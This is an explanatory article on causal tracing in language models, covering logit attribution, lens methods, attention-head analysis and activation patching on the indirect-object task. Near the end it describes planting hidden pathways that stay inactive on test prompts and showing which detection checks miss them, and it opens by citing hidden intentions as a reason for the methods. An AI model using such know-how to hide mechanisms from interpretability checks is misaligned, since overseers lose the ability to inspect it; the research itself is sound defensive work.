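# Causal tracing of attention heads, paths and logits in language models

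## How a language model turns text into a next word, and what it means to find a cause

Causal tracing is a family of methods for finding which internal parts of a language model produced a particular output. A researcher alters one part while the model runs and measures how much the output changes. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside neural networks. Researchers developed most of them from 2020 onwards, largely on small models such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

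People concerned with AI safety want causal explanations because a model can pass every test for a reason that stops holding in untested situations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that some questions call for examining a model's mechanism, including whether it has intentions that its output doesn't reveal and whether it lacks a capability.

### From text to logits

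A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split can depend on whether a space comes before a word. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the name Ralph, which is one token after a space and two ("R" and "alph") otherwise. Experiments that measure the score of a single next token therefore use names that are one token long.

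For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the case of GPT-2 small, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at that position. Every layer then does two things. Its attention heads read the stream and add their outputs to it, and after them an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) does the same. No component overwrites the stream. After the last layer, the vector at any position is therefore a plain sum:

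final vector = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLPs

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. Leaving aside some constant terms, the sum has 157 parts: one embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, can be analyzed piece by piece largely because of this additive structure. But the parts depend on one another. A head in the tenth layer computes its output from a stream that contains everything the first nine layers wrote, so a change to an early part also changes later ones. Much of the difficulty in tracing causes comes from this dependence.

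An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. It computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each position it can read. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets, and the weights sum to one. The head also computes a value vector at each position and takes the weighted average of these vectors. It then multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. Elhage and colleagues group these steps into a query-key part, which determines which positions the head reads from, and an output-value part, which determines what information it moves.

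An attention head's two parts, which determine where it attends and what it writes, are separate enough to cause mistakes. In the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, a single head could raise the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". What the head writes when it attends to "keep" does not depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at", so the same head also had to raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

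At each position, the MLP uses only that position's vector. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and compresses the list back to the original size. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. Roughly, attention heads move information between positions, while MLPs transform it and retrieve stored facts.

The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position only. A final normalisation step rescales this vector to a standard size. The unembedding matrix holds one vector for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and a token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its vector with the rescaled vector. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates every logit and divides each result by their total. The scaling factor in the normalisation depends on all 157 terms together, but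 if we treat it as a fixed number for a given input, each logit is also a sum of contributions from those terms.

### The running example

Suppose the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, named this task indirect object identification (IOI) and built a large set of such sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. A person could solve all of them by collecting the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. The task is convenient because researchers can compare the model's internals with this definite procedure. GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, is tiny by today's standards, but researchers have studied in unusual detail how it handles this task.

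The usual measure of success is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It has a simple reading in terms of probabilities. Since probabilities are exponentiated logits divided by a shared total, the total cancels when one takes a ratio:

p(Mary) / p(John) = e^(logit of Mary − logit of John)

A logit difference of 0 means even odds, and each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, or about 35 to 1, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases.

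The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, but much of the remaining probability goes to tokens other than the two names, since words like "the" can also continue the sentence. The logit difference ignores those alternatives and compares only Mary and John. It cannot show on its own which name's score changed. A drop from 3.5 to 2.5 could come from a lower score for Mary or a higher one for John.

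### The model as a graph

To find what caused the preference for Mary, we need a list of the model's parts and the connections between them. Researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components (heads, MLPs, the embedding, the logits) and whose edges run from each component to the later ones that read its output. Because every component writes to the same stream, each head connects to every head in every later layer. GPT-2 small has 9,504 such pairs of heads, and in each pair the earlier head can influence the later head's queries, keys or values.

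A circuit is a subgraph of these components and connections that someone claims is responsible for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed one with 26 heads for the IOI task. Instead of whole heads, researchers can choose as nodes single neurons or features, which are directions in activation space that each stand for one recognisable property. The behaviour can be broad or narrow. Barez and colleagues distinguish work that seeks the components behind a capability, defined by a dataset of prompts, from work that explains the model's answer to one prompt.

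### Observing and intervening

The easiest way to study a node is to observe it while the model runs normally. For example, an attention map shows how much weight a head gives to each earlier token. If a head at the final "to" puts most of its weight on "Mary", that suggests the head may contribute to the prediction. But the map covers only the query-key half of the head, so it doesn't show what the head copies from that position or whether that information affects any later computation.

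A probe, another tool for observation, is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the input, such as the tense of a verb. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still distinguished past from present with 78 to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Probes of networks trained on mixed tenses scored about the same. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In a separate comparison, starting with random vectors instead cut the probes' accuracy to between 60 and 63%.

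These were older architectures, but in transformers unused information can also persist because whatever a component adds to the residual stream stays there until another component removes it. A probe on a late layer can therefore pick up something that only early layers used. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed linguistic properties from a model's activations and found that the properties easiest to decode were not necessarily the ones its word predictions depended on. They suggested a similar explanation.

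The gap persists in newer models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) removed features from Gemma-2-9B that a truth probe weighted heavily but that had ranked low in a test of how sensitive the model's answer was to them. This flipped only 6% of the True/False answers, compared with 13 to 27% for features that ranked high on both measures and 1% for random features. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a more extreme case in a network that solves Sudoku and mazes, where removing the directions that probes had found had about as little effect as removing random directions.

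Intervening means changing the node and watching the output. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) applied both probing and intervention to the same question in BERT, an early Google language model. The study used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "elms" and "trees". To judge whether one sentence follows from the other, the model needs to work out which word is more general. Probes could detect this relation at 34 of the 36 internal locations tested, which did little to narrow down where BERT used it.

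They then picked one promising location and replaced the vector there with the vector from a different sentence pair. If BERT stored the relation there and relied on it, the answer should reverse when the two pairs had opposite relations and stay the same otherwise. After about seven million swaps, they had found several groups of examples in which the answers changed as predicted, the largest with 98 members. That is a small part of the dataset, which is why the title includes the word "partially". Still, the result is evidence that BERT uses the stored relation, which the probes could not provide.

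Neural networks are unusually good subjects for this sort of experiment because a researcher can run the same sentence through a model twice and change a single number in the second run. Any difference in the output is then due to that change. A doctor testing a drug cannot observe the same patient both with and without it, and has to compare groups instead.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

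An intervention shows that a part of the model affects the output, but the effect can travel by several routes. The terms for distinguishing these routes come from causal mediation analysis, as formulated by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His paper *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001, reposted in 2013) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects their recovery.

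The situation fits in a diagram of three boxes. The drug is on the left, recovery is on the right, and aspirin, the mediator, sits above and between them. One arrow runs straight from the drug to recovery. The other route goes up from the drug to aspirin and down from aspirin to recovery. For a single patient, the definitions are:

- Total effect: the change in recovery when the patient takes the drug and aspirin use follows as it naturally would.
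- Direct effect: the change when the patient takes the drug but keeps to the amount of aspirin they would have taken without it.
- Indirect effect: the change when the patient does not take the drug but takes the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems, but not in general. For example, a drug might work only in combination with aspirin, and a patient might take aspirin only when on the drug. The drug without aspirin does nothing, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the indirect effect is also zero. Yet the total effect is not zero, because the patient who takes the drug also takes aspirin and recovers.

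*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applies these definitions to gender bias in language models. The input text takes the place of the drug, and a neuron or attention head takes the place of aspirin. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. When "man" replaced "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find the indirect effect through one neuron, the researchers kept "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron to the value it has when the prompt contains "man".

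On a related set of sentences, changing 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. The direct and indirect effects also nearly added up to the total effect, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the model is so nonlinear.

Later work on circuits usually treats the head, which was the mediator in the early papers, as the cause. All later components together become the mediator, and the logit difference is the outcome. A head's total effect is the change in the logit difference when the head's output is altered and every later component recomputes. (Vig and colleagues would have called this the indirect effect of the input through that head.) Its direct effect is the change when the later components keep their original outputs, so that the alteration reaches the logits only through the final sum. A head that marks "John" as a repeated name might have almost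 no direct effect on the score of "Mary" but a large total effect, because it changes where a later head attends.

### How the methods came together

The swap that Geiger, Richardson and Potts performed on BERT is called an interchange intervention. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned it into a general test of hypotheses and illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y and stores the result at a certain location. On the input (1, 2, 3) the network outputs 6. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the contents of that location with what it holds on the input (4, 5, 6) should change the output to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A match on every pair of inputs would show that the location represents x + y and that the network uses it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) made such swaps part of a formal theory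 of what it means for a simple algorithm to describe a complicated network.

In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues instead tried to work out the algorithm directly from the weights, using models with at most two layers and no MLPs. The 2022 study of the IOI task combined their description of attention heads with interventions from mediation analysis.

Because of these mixed origins, researchers use several names for nearly the same operation. They copy an activation from one run of a model into another and measure the change in output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list activation patching, interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation, along with the more general term causal mediation analysis. "Causal tracing" is the most ambiguous. Some researchers use it for copying activations from an intact run into a corrupted one,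 whatever the corruption. Others use it only for the method in a 2022 study of factual recall, which corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to its embeddings. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend avoiding the name.

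## Reading what each attention head adds to the output scores

Direct logit attribution divides the logit difference among a model's components after a single run. It is the least compute-intensive way to start looking for the cause of a prediction. It uses only the vectors that the components output during that run and the model's unembedding matrix, so it needs no second prompt or altered activations.

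### Splitting the logit difference

Take the outputs of GPT-2 small's 157 components at the last position and call them c₁ to c₁₅₇. Let u(Mary) and u(John) be the unembedding vectors of the two names, and let s be the number by which the final normalisation divides the summed vector. Then, up to a constant,

logit of Mary = u(Mary) · (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₅₇) / s

The same holds for John. Subtracting one from the other and multiplying out the brackets gives

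logit difference = sum over all components of cᵢ · (u(Mary) − u(John)) / s

Each component's contribution is the dot product of its output with the difference between the two unembedding vectors, divided by s. It is positive if the output points more towards Mary than towards John. The normalisation also subtracts the vector's mean and multiplies each entry by a learned factor, but both steps are linear, so researchers can fold them into the unembedding vectors.

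Dividing by s is not linear, so researchers usually freeze s at its value from that run. The split is then exact for that run, but it does not predict what would happen without one of the components, because removing it would also change s. Some researchers leave out the scaling entirely, as Wang and colleagues did when they measured how strongly individual heads wrote towards each name. They had found that ways of approximating the scaling were complicated and gave similar results.

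Suppose the logit difference on the Mary and John sentence is 3.5 and the attribution comes out as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Component | Contribution | Effect on the odds of Mary over John |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | +2.1 | × 8.2 |
| Head B | +1.4 | × 4.1 |
| Head C | −0.9 | × 0.41 |
| Everything else | +0.9 | × 2.5 |
| Total | +3.5 | × 33 |

Heads A and B add up to exactly the total of 3.5 because head C happens to cancel the other 154 components. The match doesn't show that A and B produce the prediction alone or that the rest of the model doesn't matter. Those 154 components could each contribute almost nothing, or some could add 6 while others subtract 5.1, so it is worth looking at the whole list before naming a few heads as responsible.

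A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so its contribution can be split further by source token. Head A's 2.1 might consist of 2.3 from "Mary", −0.3 from the two occurrences of "John" and 0.1 from the remaining words. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this split to compare how much two groups of input tokens contribute to the next token's logit.

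Averaging attributions over many inputs can also reveal a rule. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies this method to a model that fills digits into a grid puzzle. One head reads from a group of neighbouring columns. When a digit was already in one of those columns, the head lowered that digit's score for every cell in the column and slightly raised it in the group's other columns. When the digit was missing from the column, the head raised its score for every cell there.

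### Decoding the stream at a middle layer

Attribution separates the final sum into its terms. A related method, the logit lens, takes the partial sum at a middle layer and decodes it as if it were the final vector, using the model's normalisation and unembedding matrix. Doing this at every layer shows how a prediction develops. In GPT-2, the decoded probabilities move fairly steadily towards the final ones.

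The logit lens assumes that a direction in the stream means the same thing at every depth, and that one can treat the later layers' contributions as zero. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, showed that the lens fails in several other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it also systematically gave some words too much probability. Averaged over a large body of text, its output differed from the model's real output by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which belong to one family but differ about 75-fold in size, differ by 0.0068 bits.

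The tuned lens corrects for both assumptions. For each layer, Belrose and colleagues kept the model unchanged and trained a matrix A and a vector b so that decoding Ah + b, instead of the stream vector h, would match the model's final output as closely as possible. The vector b approximates what later layers add on average, and A translates between the directions used at different depths. This method was far less biased than decoding h directly and predicted text better at every depth. Directions that strongly influenced the lens also tended to influence the model's own output.

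But the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final answer, so it can learn any pattern that correlates with that answer. If the model first computes an intermediate result, the lens may show the final answer instead. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports this problem and introduces an alternative, the Jacobian lens (J-lens).

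A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it lists how much each entry of the final vector changes in response to a small change in each entry of a middle-layer vector, h. The researchers averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts and over effects on the current and later positions. The lens multiplies h by the averaged table J and decodes the result, Jh. If J left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. The decoded words are those that h tends to make the model produce, now or later in the text. The method assumes that the average effect of small changes across many contexts approximates their effect in the context at hand.

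In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" at early layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers it switched to "edly", the token the model was about to write, and none of the arithmetic appeared in the output.

The J-lens has limits too. In roughly the first third of the model its readings are mostly noise, and it can only show concepts that fit in one token. In late layers, as Barez and colleagues point out, it shows little beyond the coming output. Although J comes from causal effects, reading the lens is still observation. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies it to several versions of the Olmo 3 model and warns that the readings are not evidence that the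 model uses the information. Showing that the model uses it requires an intervention. For example, when the Anthropic researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer". They swapped the Soccer direction in the stream for the Rugby one, and the model answered "Rugby".

### Working out what a head does

A contribution of 2.1 could come from a head that copies whichever name it attends to, one that raises the scores of women's names in general, or one that favours "Mary" on every prompt. To tell these apart, researchers examine both the head's attention pattern and its output-value matrix.

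Wang and colleagues did this for the three heads that most increased the logit difference on the IOI task, which they had found by path patching, a kind of intervention. At the final "to", these heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. The more weight a head put on a name, the further its output extended in the direction of that name's unembedding vector, with a correlation above 0.81. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads copy any name they attend to and called them name mover heads.

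They checked the guess with a copy score, which tests the output-value matrix alone:

1. Take the residual stream at the position of a name, just after the first MLP.
2. Multiply it by the head's output-value matrix. This gives what the head would write if it put all its attention on that name.
3. Apply the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, and check whether the same name is among the five highest-scoring tokens.

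The copy score is the share of names that pass, out of 1,000 samples. All three name movers scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%. A head that only favoured "Mary" would have failed on other names. The test supplies the attention artificially, so it doesn't measure when the head attends to a name. The evidence for that comes from the attention patterns.

Two other heads, which Wang and colleagues called negative name mover heads, reduced the logit difference, like head C in the table. They also attend to names, but they lower the score of whatever name they attend to. With the sign of the output-value matrix reversed, their copy score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

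Elhage and colleagues had earlier looked for copying across the whole vocabulary at once. They multiplied the matrices along the path from an attended token through a head's output-value matrix to the logits, and examined the eigenvalues of the product. A positive eigenvalue roughly corresponds to a group of tokens that raise one another's scores. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying. The measure only captures average behavior, so a matrix can have all positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens lower their own scores. In slightly larger models, they also saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. It is unclear whether this counts as copying, and a test for exact tokens would miss it.

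### The same heads on ordinary text

Names like "name mover" describe what heads do on one kind of sentence. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) looked at what heads do across ordinary text, using an interactive tool of the same name from Anthropic. The tool finds the passages on which a head is most active and shows where the head attends. It can also break an attention score into pairs of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to. The study covers four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, two of which earlier work had described on narrow tasks.

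Earlier researchers had identified one head as computing the width of a line of text, which it does by attending from one line break to the previous one. In HeadVis, the same head also attended between the two halves of a year, such as "1" and "776", and between the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head's internal activations fell into three separate clusters, so these behaviours seem to be unrelated. Even "attends within years" is an incomplete description, because when Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, although the tokenizer splits every year up to 1999 in the same way.

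A second head was known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages on which it was most active contained one. It seemed to copy any content the model had marked as relevant to what came next, for instance in a dialogue between two speakers. Luger and colleagues lean towards calling this a single behaviour, but they could not describe it precisely enough to test the description on new text.

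Another head shows how attention patterns can mislead even someone who looks at many of them. It attends between places and people, so it seemed to link things that belong together. Luger and colleagues tested this on 185 generated sentences that each list five cities and say they are all in one country, when one of them isn't. In 98% of the sentences, the head's attention from the country's name was stronger to the foreign city than to any other.

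This head was harder to interpret on ordinary text. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had written information about Zambia into the residual stream at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. An attention map labels each position with its token, but by the middle layers the vector at that position may also contain a lot of other information.

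Four heads are a small sample, and the team chose the line-width head because its behaviours separated so cleanly. Others can now look for more cases. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that the tool covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

### Replacing attention patterns with programs

Someone who understands where a head attends should be able to write a program that attends to the same places. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried this for every head in BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. They recorded each head's attention on simple children's stories and gave a summary to a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote a short Python function to predict the attention pattern from the sentence alone. The final library held 1,664 programs, one per head, and cost about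 $150 to produce.

They scored each program by comparing its predicted attention weights with the real ones, dividing the sum of the smaller weight in each pair by the sum of the larger. Suppose a head splits its attention 0.8 and 0.2 between two tokens and the program predicts 0.5 and 0.5. The score is (0.5 + 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.5), or 0.54. A perfect match scores 1. The main text gives an average score of 69% for GPT-2 and 74% for TinyLlama, using the best program in the library for each head. An appendix gives 61% and 67%.

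For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was written for a different head. This suggests that many of the programs capture common patterns, such as attending to the first token, rather than behavior specific to one head.

Hayes and colleagues then used the programs to replace only the heads' attention patterns, starting with the best matches. The heads kept their learned output-value matrices. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) rose by as little as 16% on average. Programs of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000% within the first 5 to 10% of heads replaced.

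A better comparison is to set the same heads' outputs to zero. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, this raised perplexity more than replacing the heads with programs did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two methods were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been zeroed or replaced. On question-answering tests, they gave nearly the same results until this had been done to about half of GPT-2's heads or a third of TinyLlama's. The heads that the programs match well often attend mostly to the first token and contribute little, so a model can do without many of them. The evidence that the programs capture useful work therefore comes mainly from the heads replaced later.

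### What the contributions leave out

Direct logit attribution counts only what a component writes directly to the output. A head that only marks "John" as a repeated name is therefore included in the row for everything else. But without that head, head A might attend to "John" and contribute −2.1 instead of 2.1.

A large contribution can also mislead, because attribution compares a head's output with zero rather than with its output on other prompts. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a head in a four-layer model whose output was much the same for any text. Later heads cancelled most of that output. The researchers picked tokens that the output favoured and built prompts around them, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Attribution showed the head contributing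 substantially to the model's preference for "bottom" over "top". They then fed the head unrelated text 300 times, and its measured contribution stayed the same. For four other heads with large contributions, the same swap changed the measured contributions drastically.

Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different right answers. On the IOI task, one could swap the two names so that "John" becomes correct. A head that always raises the score of "Mary" relative to "John" by 2.1 would then contribute 2.1 on one prompt and −2.1 on the other, averaging zero. A head that copies the right name would contribute positively on both.

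Even then, removing head A might not lower the logit difference by 2.1. Later components would receive a different residual stream and might produce different outputs, and the final scaling would change too. To find out how much the model depends on the head, a researcher has to change the head's output and rerun the rest of the model.

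## Swapping activations between two prompts

Activation patching, the copying of an activation from one run of a model into another, tests by experiment what attribution can only suggest. Most patching uses two similar prompts, a clean one that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that doesn't. The procedure is:

1. Choose a behaviour and a number that measures it, such as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
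2. Write a clean and a corrupted prompt with the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
4. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
5. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with the saved one. Let all later components recompute.
6. Compare the three outputs, then repeat for other components and average over many pairs of prompts.

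For the Mary and John sentence, the corrupted prompt could be "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". It mentions neither Mary nor John, so the model has little reason to favour either. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −0.5 on the corrupted one, and that copying one head's clean output into the corrupted run raises it to 2.3. Researchers usually express this as a normalised recovery:

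recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.3 + 0.5) / (3.5 + 0.5) = 0.70

A patch with no effect scores 0, and one that restores the full clean logit difference scores 1. The patch here scored 0.7, meaning it restored 70% of the logit difference lost to the corruption. The score is divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted values, so it becomes unstable when that gap is small.

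Components interact, so the recoveries of all heads need not add up to 1, and a recovery of 0.70 doesn't mean that the head accounts for 70% of the effect. A single score can also fall below 0 or above 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such scores as a sign that the component interacts nonlinearly with the rest of the model, but there can be a simpler explanation. Even if all effects just add up, a head that pushes the model away from the right answer has a negative recovery, and the other heads' recoveries must then sum to more than 1.

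### What the corrupted prompt changes

Patching can only find components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" traces how the model handles the landmark. Using an Italian translation as the second prompt traces where the model represents the language, but may miss the components that recall the fact. Components that respond the same way to both prompts, for example by detecting that the sentence is about a location, will seem to have no effect.

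The Mary and John sentence allows several corruptions. Heimersheim and Nanda list what each kind can trace, adapted here to the running example:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What differs from "Mary and John … John" | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Bob | The names, but not the pattern | Where the model represents which names they are |
| John and Mary … Mary | The right answer, but not its position | The identity of the indirect object |
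| Mary and John … Mary | The right answer and its position | The identity and position of the indirect object |
| Mary and John … Alice | No name occurs twice | Whether the model has detected a repeated name |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | All names and the repetition | All components relevant to the task |

The choice of which tokens to change affects which heads a researcher finds. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) looked for the known IOI heads in GPT-2 small, using 500 prompts. When they changed only the second mention of the repeated name, they found at most one of the three name mover heads in most of their tests. When they changed the two names in the first clause instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. They recommend trying different tokens when the task allows it.

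Multiple-choice questions can also be corrupted in different ways. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) changes either the symbol of the correct option or its content. A component that only tracks the letter "B" should matter when the symbol changes, while one that tracks the answer itself should matter when the content changes.

### Noise, zeros and averages

Writing matched prompts takes work, and sometimes no suitable word has the right number of tokens. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* by adding random noise to the embeddings of the important tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with swapping in a related word, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower".

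They first tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts, restoring five adjacent MLP layers at a time at the last token of the subject. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with swapped words. Noise gave a peak two to five times as high, depending on how many layers they restored together. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapping gave sharper results than noise.

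The IOI task gave some evidence of why the results differ. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average attention weight of 0.58 on the right name. Swapping the repeated name preserved this pattern, but the heads now attended to the other name, which had become the right answer. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean values of the S-inhibition heads, which reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name. This recovered 104% of the logit difference after a swap but only 49% after noise. One early head that normally helps by marking the repetition appeared to hurt performance under noise.

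This evidence, which Zhang and Nanda describe as tentative, suggests that noise removes the name and also disrupts the heads that would process it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise, a model may still complete the sentence correctly. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens whenever possible.

Ablation raises the same problem of what to put in place of an activation:

- **Zero** is the easiest value to use, but it has no special meaning to the rest of the model. Zeroing a head with a nearly constant output can disturb later layers that have adapted to it, even though the head carries no information about the prompt.
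- **The mean** over a dataset keeps this constant part and removes what varies. But an average of many activations may not resemble any of them.
- **A resampled value** comes from a run on another prompt, so the model really does produce it. It also brings in information from that prompt, which makes it sensible to average over several. If the prompt is a matched one, the value replaces only the property in which the two differ.

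Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer matched prompts because a researcher can then change one property while holding the others fixed. The choice of replacement value also affects how faithful a proposed circuit appears.

### States the model never meets in normal use

Resampling can still create an activation that the network would never produce if it replaces only part of the original. Suppose two numbers inside a network always form a point on or inside a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin. If a researcher combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. Each coordinate is ordinary, but the network never produces the two together, so its later layers could respond to the combination in any way.

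Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use this example and prove that the same can happen with almost any shape. They also test three common kinds of intervention, including one that adds the average difference between two classes to an activation. All three produce activations that differ from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other.

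Such a difference is harmless if later layers ignore it, but Grant and colleagues built a small circuit in which it misleads. Inputs of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit in the next layer adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The unit outputs zero for all four inputs. The class A average minus the class B average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first class B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit outputs 0.5. The circuit now answers "A", as intended, but only because of a unit that normally plays no part in recognising A.

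A patch can also have an effect that appears only in other contexts. In an extended version of the circuit, a context value must exceed 1 to produce a third answer without the patch. With the same patch, the circuit gives that answer when the value is above 0.75 and "A" when it is below.

One safeguard is to measure how far a patched activation lies from normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction. It flags distances above 2, and treats a flagged patch as suspect if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output.

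But distance is a poor guide to whether a patch worked for the right reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not change the models' behaviour on those prompts. Liu and Chen then ran about 1.4 million interventions. For each one that gave the expected answer, they switched the pathways off to see whether the answer changed.

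Liu and Chen scored each distance measure by how often it ranked a wrong-mechanism success as more unusual than a genuine one, where guessing gives 0.5. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two of the measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading interventions were, if anything, closer to normal activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activations can be enough to trigger a hidden pathway, while changing the answer through the real mechanism often takes a larger one. Scores for the Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 across models and tasks.

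Testing later layers worked better. Liu and Chen restricted each later neuron to its range on natural prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the logit difference disappeared. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when a pathway drove individual neurons outside their normal range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models.

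In the original models, which had no planted pathways, no successful patch of a whole activation depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. This is reassuring for ordinary patching, but the test covered only MLP neurons at the last position. It detected 80 to 94% of the planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that did not. Interventions that search for the best direction to swap are riskier. When Liu and Chen trained such a search on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81 to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through the planted pathway.

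### Measuring the change

The logit difference suits patching as well as attribution because contributions to it roughly add up, and because a head that raises the scores of all names equally does not change it.

The change in a token's probability depends heavily on its starting probability. If a patch adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" and leaves the other logits unchanged, it multiplies the odds of that token by about 7.4. That could raise its probability from 0.1% to 0.7%, or from 30% to 76%. The second change looks far more important, although the logit rose by 2 in both cases.

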